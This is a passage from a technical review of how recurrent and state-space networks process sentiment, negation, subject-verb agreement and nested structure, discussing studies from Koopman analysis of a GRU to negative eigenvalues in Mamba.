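Naiman and Azencot (2021), in *A Koopman Approach to Understanding Sequence Neural Models*, applied this idea to a 256-unit GRU that was trained on IMDB reviews and classified 87% of the test reviews correctly. They took the hidden states from 64 reviews, expressed them in their principal components, and fitted the single matrix $C$ that best predicts each state from the previous one, without using the input words. Principal components are weighted sums of the units, so the fit doesn't include nonlinear functions such as $u^2$.

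Four eigenvalues of the matrix had magnitudes above 0.99. Naiman and Azencot report that all four modes last for more than 800 tokens, measured as the time until a mode shrinks to 1% of its original size. The time constant $\tau$, which measures the decay to 37%, is shorter.

| Eigenvalue | Magnitude | Time constant τ, in tokens | Tokens until 1% remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 0.9999 | about 10,000 | about 46,000 |
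| 0.9965 | 0.9965 | about 285 | about 1,300 |
| 0.9942 ± 0.0035i (a pair) | 0.9942 | about 170 | about 790 |

Naiman and Azencot conclude that the attractor has more dimensions than the single line described in the 2019 study. The difference is smaller than it seems, because by their cutoff the LSTM in that study would also have had about three slow modes. The 2019 study described a line because one of these modes lasted about ten times as long as the others.

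### What the fitted eigenvalues measure

The eigenvalues of $C$ also mean something different from those of $J_{rec}$. The fit leaves out the words, so it attributes any regularity in the text to the network. Suppose a one-unit network follows $h_t = 0.9\,h_{t-1} + x_t$, where $x_t$ is the input from the current word. Enthusiastic reviews tend to stay enthusiastic, so a high state predicts more positive words. If $x_t$ averages $0.05\,h_{t-1}$, the best prediction of $h_t$ is $0.95\,h_{t-1}$. The fitted time constant is then 19.5 tokens, although the network's own is 9.5.

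Naiman and Azencot padded the reviews with zeros to 1,000 tokens. They note that fewer than 2% of IMDB reviews reach 800 words, so at least a fifth of the steps in almost every review are padding. If the state barely moves during those steps, the padding pulls the fitted eigenvalues toward 1.

Two measures of accuracy are meant to show that $C$ can stand in for the network. Predictions made with $C$ gave the same label as the network for more than 99% of the test reviews. However, each prediction started from the network's true previous state and covered only one step. A rule that predicts no change would probably also agree with the network on most reviews, since a single token rarely changes the label.

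The other measure is the squared error divided by the squared length of the state, which averaged 0.095. Its square root is 0.31, so the typical error was about 31% of the state's length. In the 2019 study, one-step linearization around the nearest fixed point had an error of around 10%. The networks and datasets differ, but these figures are not evidence that one matrix for the whole state space is more accurate than local ones.

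### Do the eigenvectors show which words matter?

Naiman and Azencot argue that their eigenvectors have an advantage over a single line attractor because the eigenvectors directly show how important each word is. They shade each word in a review according to the size of the state's component along chosen eigenvectors. The shading darkens at words such as "amazing" for the eigenvectors with the two real eigenvalues, and at words such as "mess" and "muddled" for those with the complex pair. They infer that the first pair of eigenvectors counts positive words and the second counts negative words.

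To check this, they applied the readout to each pair's part of the state separately. For all 64 reviews, one pair gave a value below 0.5 and the other a value above 0.5. Two counters would produce this pattern, since a count is never negative, but so would a constant offset in each pair. It would be better to test whether each pair's contribution grows with the number of positive or negative words in the review.

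A line attractor can also show the importance of words. Researchers can measure how far each word moves the state along the line, and the sign of the movement distinguishes praise from complaint. The shading uses only the magnitude, so it needs separate eigenvectors for praise and complaint. It also depends on the whole state after a word, which includes everything the network has read before, so isolating one word's effect would require looking at the change in shading. The shading also leaves out some sentiment words, as Naiman and Azencot acknowledge for "good" in their positive example. They don't compare the two methods on a common measure of word importance in the main text, so the claimed advantage rests on how the results look.

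### Can one matrix represent "not"?

Naiman and Azencot also collected 256 reviews that contain "not bad" or "not good" and found an eigenvector whose shading highlights phrases with context. The highlighted phrases in their two published examples include "not bad", "terribly wrong" and "quite ok". This suggests that the state moves in a particular direction during such phrases, consistent with the finding that modifiers push it off the line. The nonlinear GRU produced those states and the eigenvector only describes where they lie, so the result is not evidence that the matrix $C$ can do what the network does with "not".

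Simple arithmetic shows what gets lost. Let the state consist of a running total $s$ and a modifier signal $m$, together with a constant 1. "Not" sets $m$ to 1. The valence words change the total and reset $m$ to 0:

$$\text{good:}\quad s \to s + 1 - 2m \qquad\qquad \text{bad:}\quad s \to s - 1 + 2m$$

Starting from $s = 0$, "good" leads to +1 and "not good" to −1. Each rule is linear in $s$, $m$ and 1, so a separate matrix for each word can represent negation exactly. But if "good" and "bad" are equally common whatever the state, a single matrix fitted without the words predicts the average of the two rules, $s \to s$, which doesn't depend on the modifier $m$.

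The model must include a product of the word and the state, as in Maheswaranathan and Sussillo's bilinear model, so the matrix must depend on the word. Giving $C$ an extra term $Bx_t$ for the current word would not help, because "good" would then have the same effect after every opening.

Koopman's theory doesn't rule this out, because it would apply to the network and the text together if each word determined the next. Naiman and Azencot make roughly this assumption when they treat the input sequence as following some unknown rule. But in real reviews, "not" can be followed by "good", "bad" or "in", and no rule based only on the current word can predict which. The fitted matrix describes average behaviour over a set of reviews, so it is better suited to showing how long information lasts than to showing how one word changes the effect of another.

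### Scores for phrases

Attribution methods divide the network's output for one text among its words, without describing the dynamics. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo regard the input Jacobian as related to these methods, because it also measures how sensitive the network is to each word. Most attribution methods score words one at a time, which is a problem for phrases like "not good", where the sentiment depends on the combination.

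*Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) introduces contextual decomposition, a method for scoring whole phrases in LSTMs. The method splits the state at every step into $h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t$, where $\beta_t$ comes only from the words in the chosen phrase and $\gamma_t$ contains everything that involves other words. The phrase's score is $w^\top \beta_T$, calculated at the end of the text.

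The difficulty is to carry this split through the nonlinear functions, since $\tanh(a + b)$ is not $\tanh a + \tanh b$. The method measures how much a term adds when it comes first and how much when it comes last, and takes the average:

$$L(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\tanh a + \big[\tanh(a+b) - \tanh b\big]\Big)$$

For $a = 1$ and $b = -2$, $a$ contributes 0.48 and $b$ contributes −1.24. These add up to −0.76, which is $\tanh(a + b) = \tanh(-1)$, so the split is exact. When the LSTM multiplies a gate by new content, products of two terms from the phrase are added to $\beta_t$, and products that involve a word outside the phrase are added to $\gamma_t$.

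Negation can be measured as an interaction, which is the score of the phrase "not good" minus the separate scores of "not" and "good". If the phrase scores −1, "good" +1 and "not" 0, the interaction is −2. Murdoch and colleagues found that these interactions clearly separated phrases like "not good" from phrases like "not bad" in an LSTM trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The network had therefore learned to combine the words rather than just treat "not" as negative.

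Very different networks can have the same score. In each of the three networks in the table of routes, "good" has a final effect of +1 in plain text and −1 after "not", so a score based on the final output would give the same interaction of −2. We couldn't tell from that score whether "not" had changed the push of "good" or the selection vector. We also can't use a score for one text to predict what happens if five words separate "not" from "good", or which part of the state we would have to delete to stop the negation, whereas Maheswaranathan and Sussillo's account does make such predictions.

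Phrase scores could help test those predictions. If the modifier signal decays with time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 tokens, the interaction between "not" and "good" should shrink at a similar rate as neutral words come between them. A score that stayed constant over ten words and then dropped at the end of the clause would be evidence that the network also tracks grammar.

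## Grammatical number and nesting in recurrent language models

After every word of a text, a language model gives each word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities depend on whether the subject is singular or plural, whether a clause is still open and what the text is about. These facts matter for different lengths of text, since a topic can last for pages, while the number of a subject matters only until its verb. A review classifier has a much simpler job because it mainly needs to keep one running total.

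A network can't get subject-verb agreement right by adding up evidence from every noun. If it added 1 for each plural noun and subtracted 1 for each singular one, "The keys to the cabinet" and "The cabinet for the keys" would both total 0, but the first needs "are" and the second needs "is". For "The keys to the cabinet by the door", the total would be −1 and the network would wrongly predict "is". The network has to store whether the subject is singular or plural, keep that unchanged through the nouns that follow, and clear it after the verb.

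Subject–verb agreement is the best-studied case because each sentence has a clear right answer. Researchers give the network the beginning of a sentence and check whether it assigns a higher probability to the correct verb form than to the wrong one, a test that random guessing would pass half the time.

### Two units that carry number

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied an LSTM with two layers of 650 units and a vocabulary of 50,000 words, which another group had trained on English Wikipedia. They set one unit at a time to zero and repeated the agreement test, which shows what the network loses without that unit. They didn't search for fixed points or linearize the network.

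Two of the 1,300 units stood out. Removing unit 776 affected sentences with plural subjects, and removing unit 988 affected sentences with singular subjects.

| Beginning of the sentence | Correct verb | Full network | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The boy | greets | 100% | small change | small change |
| The boy near the car | greets | 99.2% | small change | small change |
| The boy near the cars | greets | 87.2% | small change | 54.2% |
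| The boys near the car | greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | small change |
| The boys near the cars | greet | 99.0% | 78.3% | small change |

A loss of less than 10 points counts as a small change here. Removing unit 776 lowered accuracy on a large set of natural sentences from 93.9% to 75.3%.

When the verb directly follows the subject, the network can still make it agree without either long-range unit. Lakretz and colleagues found ten other units that also record number but switch to the number of each new noun. Removing these ten together damaged agreement in the easy sentences significantly more than removing random sets of ten did. So the network has a short-range record of the latest noun's number, spread over several units, and a long-range record of the subject's number in two units.

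This seems to conflict with the sentiment networks, where single units explained little. The difference probably arises because an LSTM's gates act on each unit separately. If one unit held a mixture of number and topic, closing its gate to protect the number would also stop the topic from changing. Quantities that must last for different lengths of time are therefore easier to control in separate units. This matters less in the sentiment classifiers, because their main quantity lasts for the whole review.

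### Store, protect, release

In symbols, an LSTM's three gates act on each unit's memory $C$ and output $h$ as follows:

$$C_t = f_t\,C_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde C_t \qquad\qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(C_t)$$

Here $f$, $i$ and $o$ are the forget, input and output gates, and $\tilde C$ is the new content.

The table shows the plural unit's values through "The keys to the cabinet are". These values are invented, but they match the pattern in the trained network. After "The", the unit still holds 0.40 from earlier text.

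| Word read | Forget gate | Input gate | New content | Memory afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keys | 0.02 | 0.98 | −0.99 | −0.96 |
| to | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.20 | −0.94 |
| the | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.10 | −0.92 |
| cabinet | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.90 | −0.88 |

At "keys", the unit clears its old content and stores a negative value, which stands for a plural subject. During the next three words, the forget gate is almost fully open and the input gate almost closed. The new content at "cabinet" has the opposite sign, but the unit stores very little of it. If the gates had been set as they were for "keys", the memory would be +0.86 after "cabinet" and the plural would be lost.

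The output gate opens just before the verb. With $o = 1$, the unit's output is $\tanh(-0.88) \approx -0.71$. Suppose its readout weight is −2 for "are" and +2 for "is". The unit then adds 1.4 to the logit of "are" and subtracts 1.4 from that of "is", which multiplies the odds of "are" over "is" by about 17. In the trained network, the weights from the two number units to singular and plural verbs also have opposite signs.

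The real gates differ from this scheme in that the input gate stays partly open for one word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns, where the second noun carries the number, as in "the car keys".

### What controls the gates

Elman plotted the paths a small network followed as it processed relative clauses. The paths for singular and plural subjects stayed apart until the main verb, but the plots couldn't show why. In the LSTM, the gates keep these paths apart, so the gates must receive some signal of when the verb is due.

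To find units that follow sentence structure, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear model to predict from the hidden state how many phrases were still open at each word. They chose test words so that this number didn't simply grow with position in the sentence. The model explained 85% of the variance. The activity of unit 1150, which had one of the largest weights, regularly rose between the subject and its verb and fell sharply afterwards, even when another clause with its own verb came in between.

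Unit 1150 also has unusually strong connections to both number units, with strongly positive weights to their forget gates and strongly negative weights to their input gates. While it is active, it therefore pushes both units to keep their stored values and block new input. When its activity turns negative after the verb, the effect reverses and the number units can update.

This amounts to a line attractor that the sentence switches on and off. With $f = 1$ and $i = 0$, the update becomes $C_t = C_{t-1}$, so every value of the memory is a fixed point. The modes of the sentiment networks had fixed time constants, but here grammar determines how long a value lasts. A similar circuit could end the scope of "not" at a clause boundary, though the sentiment studies didn't look for one.

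The evidence for unit 1150 is weaker than for the number units. Removing the syntax units as a group lowered accuracy in most of the tested conditions with an intervening noun. But in tests that removed single units, including unit 1150, only removing one of the two number units consistently reduced accuracy in the hard sentences to around chance. Other units must be able to supply part of unit 1150's signal.

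### Correcting the state at the subject

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, had studied the same English LSTM using diagnostic classifiers. These are simple models, trained here to predict the number of the main verb from the network's internal values. They use a whole layer instead of single units.

A classifier trained to detect number from the network's state at the subject did poorly on states a few words later, while classifiers trained on states between the subject and the verb also worked at other positions in that span. The network seems to represent number in one form at the subject and in a more stable form afterwards. In sentences where the LSTM later chose the wrong verb form, the classifiers were less accurate even at the subject, before any misleading noun had appeared.

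Giulianelli and colleagues stopped the network right after the subject, computed how the classifier's error depended on each value in the network's state, and moved the values a small step in the direction that reduced the error. The network then processed the rest of the sentence. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on natural sentences, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on versions with random words in the same grammatical roles.

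The test set has 41 natural sentences and nine nonsense versions of each. The first gain is only three sentences, from 32 to 35. The second is 18 sentences out of 369, which is more informative, although the nonsense sentences are variants of the same 41 structures. The method can't correct a language model in ordinary use, because the researchers used the right answer to decide which way to push the state. It does show that the LSTM uses the information the classifiers read, since changing that information at the subject changed the verb it predicted several words later.

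The two studies disagree about where errors come from. Lakretz and colleagues observed that the long-range units were almost always right, even when the network chose the wrong verb, and suspected interference from the short-range units. The classifiers may have picked up mostly short-range units at the subject, which would explain both results. One could test this by correcting only the two number units and then only the ten short-range ones.

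### The same gates in twenty Italian networks

Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, repeated the study on 20 LSTMs trained on Italian Wikipedia, which differed only in their random starting weights. In 19 of them, the most important number unit had the same gate pattern as in English. In seven of these, a single unit recorded both numbers, one as a positive value and the other as a negative value. These results are much better evidence of a recurring solution than the sentiment studies offer for modifiers, because the removal experiment in those studies covers one GRU. But the researchers didn't look for syntax units in Italian, so the evidence for the part of the circuit that controls the gates comes from the English work.

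Removing two units reduced average accuracy to chance when a plural subject was followed by a singular noun. Removing more reduced it to about 10%, so the networks predicted the singular nearly every time. The short-range units explain part of this, since the most recent noun was singular. But accuracy stayed higher in all 20 networks when a singular subject was followed by a plural noun. The networks apparently default to the singular and use the long-range units mainly to mark plurals.

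Gender works in a similar way. In Italian, an adjective after "is" has to match the subject's gender, and removing about three units reduced the networks' accuracy on this agreement to chance.

### Two subjects at once

If so few units carry grammatical number over long distances, the network should fail when it has to track the number of two nouns at once. Lakretz and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters". The network must remember the number of "boy" until "knows", and also the number of "farmer" past "fathers" until "watches". When it reads "farmer", the long-range unit is already in use for "boy".

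The Italian network studied most closely failed as predicted on sentences with one subject and verb pair nested inside another. When the two subjects differed in number and other words separated the inner subject from its verb, the network got the inner verb wrong more than half the time, usually giving it the number of the outer subject. It did better on the outer verb, even though that verb is further from its subject. When the inner subject and verb were adjacent, as in "The boy that the farmer watches knows the daughters", it stayed above chance on the inner verb because the short-range units could handle the agreement. It made almost no errors when one subject and verb pair ended before the next began.

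The researchers then asked 61 Italian students to detect errors in sentences of the same types. The students also missed more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one. But they did not have significantly more trouble when a phrase separated the inner subject from its verb. In those sentences they stayed slightly above chance ($p = 0.028$), while the network fell below chance.

The resemblance is real but not very specific, since any reader with limited memory might do worst on the middle of a sentence like this. The two error rates also measure different things, since the network predicted verbs while the students looked for mistakes in finished sentences. The network's failure is the stronger result, because the researchers derived it from the mechanism before testing it.

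### Deeper nesting

Sentences with several levels of nesting are rare in ordinary text, so the Italian networks may have been trained on too few to learn them. Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021), in *Can RNNs Learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, avoided this problem by using an artificial language. Its sentences consist of nested nouns and verbs that agree in number, with filler words in between. The researchers could vary the depth of nesting and the number of fillers separately. They trained six kinds of recurrent network, two of which had an explicit stack, a memory from which the network retrieves the latest item first.

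All six kinds of network handled more fillers than they had seen in training, but none reliably handled deeper nesting, including the networks with a stack. Results also differed between verbs, which the average does not show. In very deep sentences, LSTMs often did well on the innermost verbs but failed on the middle ones, and one LSTM also did well on the outermost verbs. Psychologists call an advantage for the latest items a recency effect and an advantage for the first items a primacy effect. The short-range units would explain the recency effect, and the long-range units would explain the primacy effect. People have a comparable weakness in that they tend to accept a doubly nested sentence that is missing its middle verb.

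One LSTM did learn to hold the grammatical numbers of up to three nouns at once, in its unit 23. Whether the latest noun was singular or plural made a large difference to the unit's value, and the numbers of the earlier nouns made smaller differences within each case. At each verb, the number needed next became easy to read. With twelve fillers between words instead of two, the network lost the earlier noun's number even at a nesting depth of two.

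This LSTM's training data was full of nested sentences, unlike that of the Italian networks. The limit of one long-range number therefore comes from training on ordinary text, not from the LSTM itself.

### Counting by shrinking and growing

Much older work on tiny networks explains how one value can hold several levels of nesting. It used the language $a^n b^n$, in which some number of a's is followed by the same number of b's, as in "aaabbb". Each $a$ opens a level and each $b$ closes one. The network predicts the next letter, so it has to track how many b's remain. Wiles and Elman found a solution in *Learning to count without a counter* (1995), and Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman analysed it in detail in *A recurrent neural network that learns to count* (1999).

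These studies use fixed points and eigenvalues, but with the input held constant rather than set to zero. Reading $a$ applies one map to the state and reading $b$ applies another, each with its own fixed point.

The principle needs only one number. Let the state start at 1, let every $a$ halve its distance from 0, and let every $b$ double it:

| Letter | a | a | a | b | b | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
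| State | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

During the $b$'s, the network predicts another $b$ as long as the state is below 0.75. When the state returns to 1, it predicts the $a$ that begins the next string. This works for any $n$, because $n$ halvings and $n$ doublings cancel. A counter that moved in equal steps would eventually reach the limit of a unit's range.

The trained networks use negative factors, so the state alternates between sides of the fixed point as it approaches or leaves. Bodén and Blair (2003), in *Learning the Dynamics of Embedded Clauses*, describe two conditions that Rodriguez and colleagues identified. First, the contraction under $a$ and the expansion under $b$ must be inverses, with eigenvalues of about −0.7 and −1.4 in practice. Second, the fixed points must line up. The fixed point for $b$ is a saddle, and the first $b$ moves the state toward it along its attracting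 direction. The distance that encodes the count is not lost in this jump because it lies along the repelling direction.

Small errors make the network miscount long strings. If $b$ multiplies the state by 1.9 instead of 2, the final state is $0.95^n$. This falls below 0.75 at $n = 6$, and the network then predicts one $b$ too many. Noise has a similar effect. After twelve $a$'s the state is about 0.00024, and an error of 0.0001 at this point grows to 0.41 by the end of the string.

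### Spirals and stacks

Bodén and Blair trained 1,200 networks with two state units on strings with up to ten a's, and about 150 learned the task. In their architecture, each letter has its own recurrent weights, whereas in Elman's the recurrent weights are the same for every letter, and each letter only adds a constant. In about 80% of the successful networks, the state counted by jumping from side to side. Another 15% used a solution that two-unit Elman networks never learn. In this solution, the state spirals in toward a fixed point during the a's and spirals out again in the opposite direction during the b's, turning about 60 degrees at each letter.

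| Solution | Size of eigenvalue for a | Size of eigenvalue for b | Average longest n | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side to side | 0.68 | 1.42 | 18.9 | 29 |
| Spiral | 0.97 | 1.27 | 12.6 | 19 |

Both kinds generalised beyond the training strings, so the networks hadn't just memorised ten cases. But they failed at fairly low counts, as expected of weights that only roughly meet the conditions.

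Bodén and Blair then allowed an $a$ to appear after the first $b$, as in "aabaabbb", so that the letters work like opening and closing brackets. The side-to-side networks got an average of 78 out of 100 new strings correct, compared with 52 for the spiral networks, even though the spiral looks well suited to this language because its state after "aaaabb" is almost the same as after "aa". None of 300 networks learned the bracket language from random starting weights, and networks had to learn $a^n b^n$ first.

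Counting is simpler than nested agreement, which requires the network to remember whether each subject was singular or plural as well as how many subjects still need a verb. Rodriguez and Wiles (1997), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn to Implement Symbol-Sensitive Counting*, came closer to nested agreement with a network that learned a simple palindrome language, in which the second half of each string mirrors the first.

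A general method comes from a proof by Siegelmann and Sontag that recurrent networks with unlimited precision can compute anything a computer can. They store a whole stack in one value $z$. Let 0 stand for singular and 1 for plural. Adding a subject with number $s$ changes $z$ to

$$\frac{z}{4} + \frac{2s+1}{4}$$

For "The boys that the farmer watches know", $z$ starts at 0. "Boys" changes it to 3/4, and "farmer" changes it to 3/16 + 1/4 = 7/16. This is below 1/2, so the latest subject is singular and the next verb is "watches". The network then removes this subject by computing $4z - 1$, which returns $z$ to 3/4. This is above 1/2, so the remaining subject is plural and the outer verb is "know".

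Each new subject makes the effect of earlier subjects on $z$ four times smaller. The outer subject changes $z$ by 1/2 when it is alone, by 1/8 after one more subject and by 1/32 after two. Unit 23 also stored earlier nouns at smaller scales, and Lakretz and colleagues suggest that this pattern could be a general way for networks to implement a stack.

But a stack of this kind doesn't explain the errors in very deep sentences. It stores the outermost subject at the finest scale, so it should lose that subject first. The LSTM with the primacy effect lost the middle subjects first. This LSTM probably combines a stack-like code for recent nouns with a separate store for the first noun.

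### What the dynamics do without input

The search for fixed points in the sentiment networks worked because their states settle on a line when the input stops, but the states of language models may not settle. In *A Recurrent Neural Network Without Chaos*, Laurent and von Brecht (2016) trained an LSTM with 228 units on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, then ran it with zero input. Two states that differed by at most $10^{-7}$ in each entry soon moved far apart, a sensitivity characteristic of chaos, and neither settled.

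Vakilipourtakalou and Mou (2020), in *How Chaotic Are Recurrent Neural Networks?*, found the opposite in networks trained on *Anna Karenina*. Without input, every run of their vanilla RNN and LSTM ended with the same word repeated, and plots of the hidden states showed them approaching a single point. When the networks received their own most probable word as the next input, they ended in repeating cycles, which for the LSTM averaged about 4,000 words. Vakilipourtakalou and Mou judged most runs by the predicted words, so they could have missed small movements in the hidden state. The two studies' networks also differed in size and training text, so both results may be correct.

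A search for fixed points under zero input would find little in either case, because the states either all end at one point or never settle. The number units in the agreement LSTM hold their values because of recent input, so it would be better to start with fixed points under typical words or phrases.

Real text also suppresses the chaos. When Laurent and von Brecht fed their LSTM actual words, two runs from very different starting states converged after about 70 words. By then, the state depended mostly on the words rather than on where the run had started.

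### A language model with one resting state

If chaos disappears when the network reads, it may not be useful for language at all. Laurent and von Brecht tested this with a gated network that can't be chaotic without input:

$$h_t = \theta_t \odot \tanh(h_{t-1}) + \eta_t \odot \tanh(W x_t)$$

The gates $\theta$ and $\eta$ lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the old state and the new word. With zero input, only the first term remains. Because $|\tanh(h)|$ is never larger than $|h|$ and the gate stays below 1 by a fixed margin, every unit shrinks toward 0. The zero state is therefore the only attractor.

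Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. A perplexity of 100 is equivalent to choosing at random among 100 equally likely words. On the Penn Treebank, the new network had a perplexity of 106.3, and an LSTM with the same number of parameters had 105.1. On a larger collection of text, the new network had 142.0 and the LSTM 139.9. A language model of that period could evidently do almost as well with much simpler dynamics.

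The network can still process context. As *Chaos-Free Networks are Stable Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) points out, its new content depends only on the current input, so the old state can influence it only through the gates. Differentiating the update at zero input gives

$$(J_{inp})_{ij} = \eta_i W_{ij} + \theta_i(1-\theta_i)\tanh(h_i)\,V^{\theta}_{ij}$$

where $h_i$ is the unit's old value and $V^{\theta}$ contains the words' weights on the gate $\theta$. Much as in the UGRNN, the second term changes sign with the old state, so a word like "not" could reverse this part of the next word's effect. This requires a state that lasts for a few words, but no line of fixed points.

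A network whose only attractor is zero can still have a long memory. Laurent and von Brecht fed a two-layer network of this kind 1,000 words and then zeros. The slowest units in the first layer faded after 10 to 20 steps, while those in the second layer lasted for about 100, which is longer than the gap between most subjects and their verbs.

Networks with similar perplexity may still differ in how well they handle grammar. Perplexity averages over all words, and few of them are verbs separated from their subjects by a misleading noun. A network could get most of those verbs wrong with little effect on its perplexity. Testing the chaos-free network on "The keys to the cabinet" would show whether it learns the same kind of number units as the LSTM.

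## State-space and looped language models

Newer language models use recurrence in two ways. State-space models such as Mamba recur over words, like a GRU, so each step reads one more word. Looped models recur over depth, applying the same block of layers several times to a whole text at once. Both have hidden states, Jacobians and fixed points, but a fixed point over words can store what the network has read, while a fixed point over depth is the end of a calculation on a text that doesn't change.

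### A linear update that depends on the word

A GRU has to process a text strictly in order, because its nonlinear update is hard to compute for many words in parallel. State-space models avoid this problem with an update that is linear in the old state. One layer of such a model computes

$$h_t = A(x_t)\,h_{t-1} + B(x_t)\,x_t$$

where $x_t$ is the layer's input at word $t$. The matrices $A$ and $B$ depend on the word, which is why Mamba is called a selective state-space model. Its matrix $A$ is diagonal, with entries

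$$\lambda_i(x_t) = e^{-a_i\,\Delta(x_t)} \qquad\qquad \Delta(x_t) = \ln\left(1 + e^{\,w_\Delta^\top x_t + \delta}\right)$$

The numbers $a_i$, $w_\Delta$ and $\delta$ come from training. Since $a_i$ and the step size $\Delta$ are positive, every $\lambda_i$ lies between 0 and 1.

Much of the earlier analysis is simpler here. For a given sequence of inputs to the layer, the recurrent Jacobian is $A(x_t)$ itself, so no approximation error builds up over a review. Its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, and the time constant is $1/(a_i\,\Delta(x_t))$ tokens. With $a_i = 1$, a word with $\Delta = 0.01$ gives an eigenvalue of 0.99 and a time constant of 100 tokens, while a word with $\Delta = 3$ erases 95% of the old value.

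The new content is also proportional to $\Delta$, so a word with a very small step size keeps almost all of the old state and adds almost nothing to it. The number units in LSTM language models also kept their old value while blocking new input, but they used two gates to do so.

A search for fixed points under zero input would miss this kind of memory. When the input is a zero vector, $\Delta$ is still positive, so the layer's state shrinks to 0, the only fixed point. But when the input is a word with a tiny $\Delta$, every state is a slow point.

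### Where "not" can act in Mamba

The consequences for modifiers follow from the equations. They are a derivation, not a finding about trained models.

Within one layer, the old state and the new word interact only through the product $A(x_t)\,h_{t-1}$. A word can shrink what earlier words left in the state, but it can't reverse its sign or move it to another entry. This rules out the update in the earlier example, where "good" changed the running total $s$ to $s + 1 - 2m$, with $m$ the modifier signal. The matrix for "good", acting on $(s, m)$, has the rows (1, −2) and (0, 0). A selective state-space model has a separate matrix for each word, but each matrix is diagonal, so it can't contain the off-diagonal −2.

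A single layer can still imitate a single negation. Suppose it has two extra entries, $p$ and $q$, and the logit is $s + 2p - 2q$. "Not" adds 1 to both entries, and these additions cancel in the logit. "Good" adds 1 to $s$ and erases $p$, while "bad" subtracts 1 from $s$ and erases $q$.

| Text | s | p | q | Logit | Correct total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| not | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
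| not good | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| not bad | −1 | 1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| not bad, good | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2 |

The last row is wrong because "good" erases $p$, which still held the credit for "not bad". The layer would have to move that credit into $s$ first, which a diagonal matrix can't do.

Mamba has other parts that can combine "not" with "good". Before the update, it uses a short convolution to mix each word's vector with those of the few words before it, then applies a nonlinear function. Let $g$ be 1 if the current word is "good" and $n$ be 1 if the previous word is "not", with both 0 otherwise. The expression $2\,\text{ReLU}(g - n) - \text{ReLU}(g)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, equals +1 for "good" and −1 for "not good". The layer can then add the correct value to its total. This works only if "not" is within the convolution's window.

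For longer gaps, the model can use the layer's output, which the layer computes by multiplying its state by quantities that depend on the current word, including an output gate. If the state holds a fading trace of "not", the output at "good" can contain the product of that trace and a weight for "good", as in the bilinear model of the sentiment GRU. The product doesn't enter the state of the layer that computes it, but the layer above receives it as input and can add it to a running total. A Mamba model could therefore keep the modifier in one layer and the sentiment in another.

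A modifier barcode computed from a single layer's update would not capture this route. To repeat the analysis, researchers would have to treat the states of all layers, together with the recent inputs held by the convolutions, as one hidden state. The update of this larger state is nonlinear, but no layer receives information from the layers above it, so the full recurrent Jacobian is block-triangular. Its eigenvalues are the $\lambda_i$ of all the layers, plus zeros for the convolutions, and none is negative or complex for any word. The GRU trained on the toy language timed "not" with a pair of rotating modes, which need complex eigenvalues, so a Mamba model would have to time it differently.

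### Double negation and parity

If each "not" reverses the meaning of what follows, two cancel and three act like one. A network that handles any number of them has to track whether the count so far is odd or even, called its parity. The simplest solution is to store a sign that starts at +1 and multiply it by −1 at every "not". This requires a state update with an eigenvalue of −1, which Mamba's update excludes.

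In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) study networks with any finite number of layers, finite numerical precision and updates that are linear in the state. They prove that such a network can compute parity for inputs of any length only if some input gives a layer's matrix $A$ an eigenvalue that is negative or not real. Sarrof and colleagues had proved this for diagonal matrices, and the new proof extends it to all others.

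The proof considers a network that receives the same symbol repeatedly. If all the eigenvalues are real and non-negative, the state either grows without limit or approaches a final value from one side. With finite precision, successive states eventually become indistinguishable to the network, while the correct answer keeps alternating between odd and even.

As a remedy, Grazzi and colleagues replace each diagonal entry $\lambda$ in Mamba with $2\lambda - 1$, which extends the range from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] without requiring more computation. They make a similar change to DeltaNet, a linear recurrent network whose matrices are not diagonal. They trained the networks on sequences of 3 to 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of 40 to 256. The table gives the best score from three runs, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

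| Model | Parity | Modular arithmetic without brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba, eigenvalues in [0, 1] | 0.000 | 0.095 |
| Mamba, eigenvalues in [−1, 1] | 1.000 | 0.241 |
| DeltaNet, eigenvalues in [0, 1] | 0.017 | 0.314 |
| DeltaNet, eigenvalues in [−1, 1] | 1.000 | 0.971 |
| Transformer | 0.022 | 0.031 |

Modular arithmetic is harder because the answer can take more than two values. Grazzi and colleagues prove that counting modulo 3 requires a product of the matrices to have a complex eigenvalue, so that the state can rotate through three positions. Products of DeltaNet's matrices can have complex eigenvalues, while products of real diagonal matrices cannot, which probably explains DeltaNet's much better score.

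The theorem has little bearing on ordinary double negation, because it concerns inputs of unlimited length and few sentences contain more than two or three negators. A network with positive eigenvalues could count negators up to three, and a later layer could map the counts 0, 1, 2 and 3 to alternating signs. The theorem does imply that this solution will fail beyond some input length, as the original Mamba did in the parity test. The theorem doesn't cover nonlinear updates like the GRU's, so it doesn't settle whether the sentiment GRU cancels a double negation.

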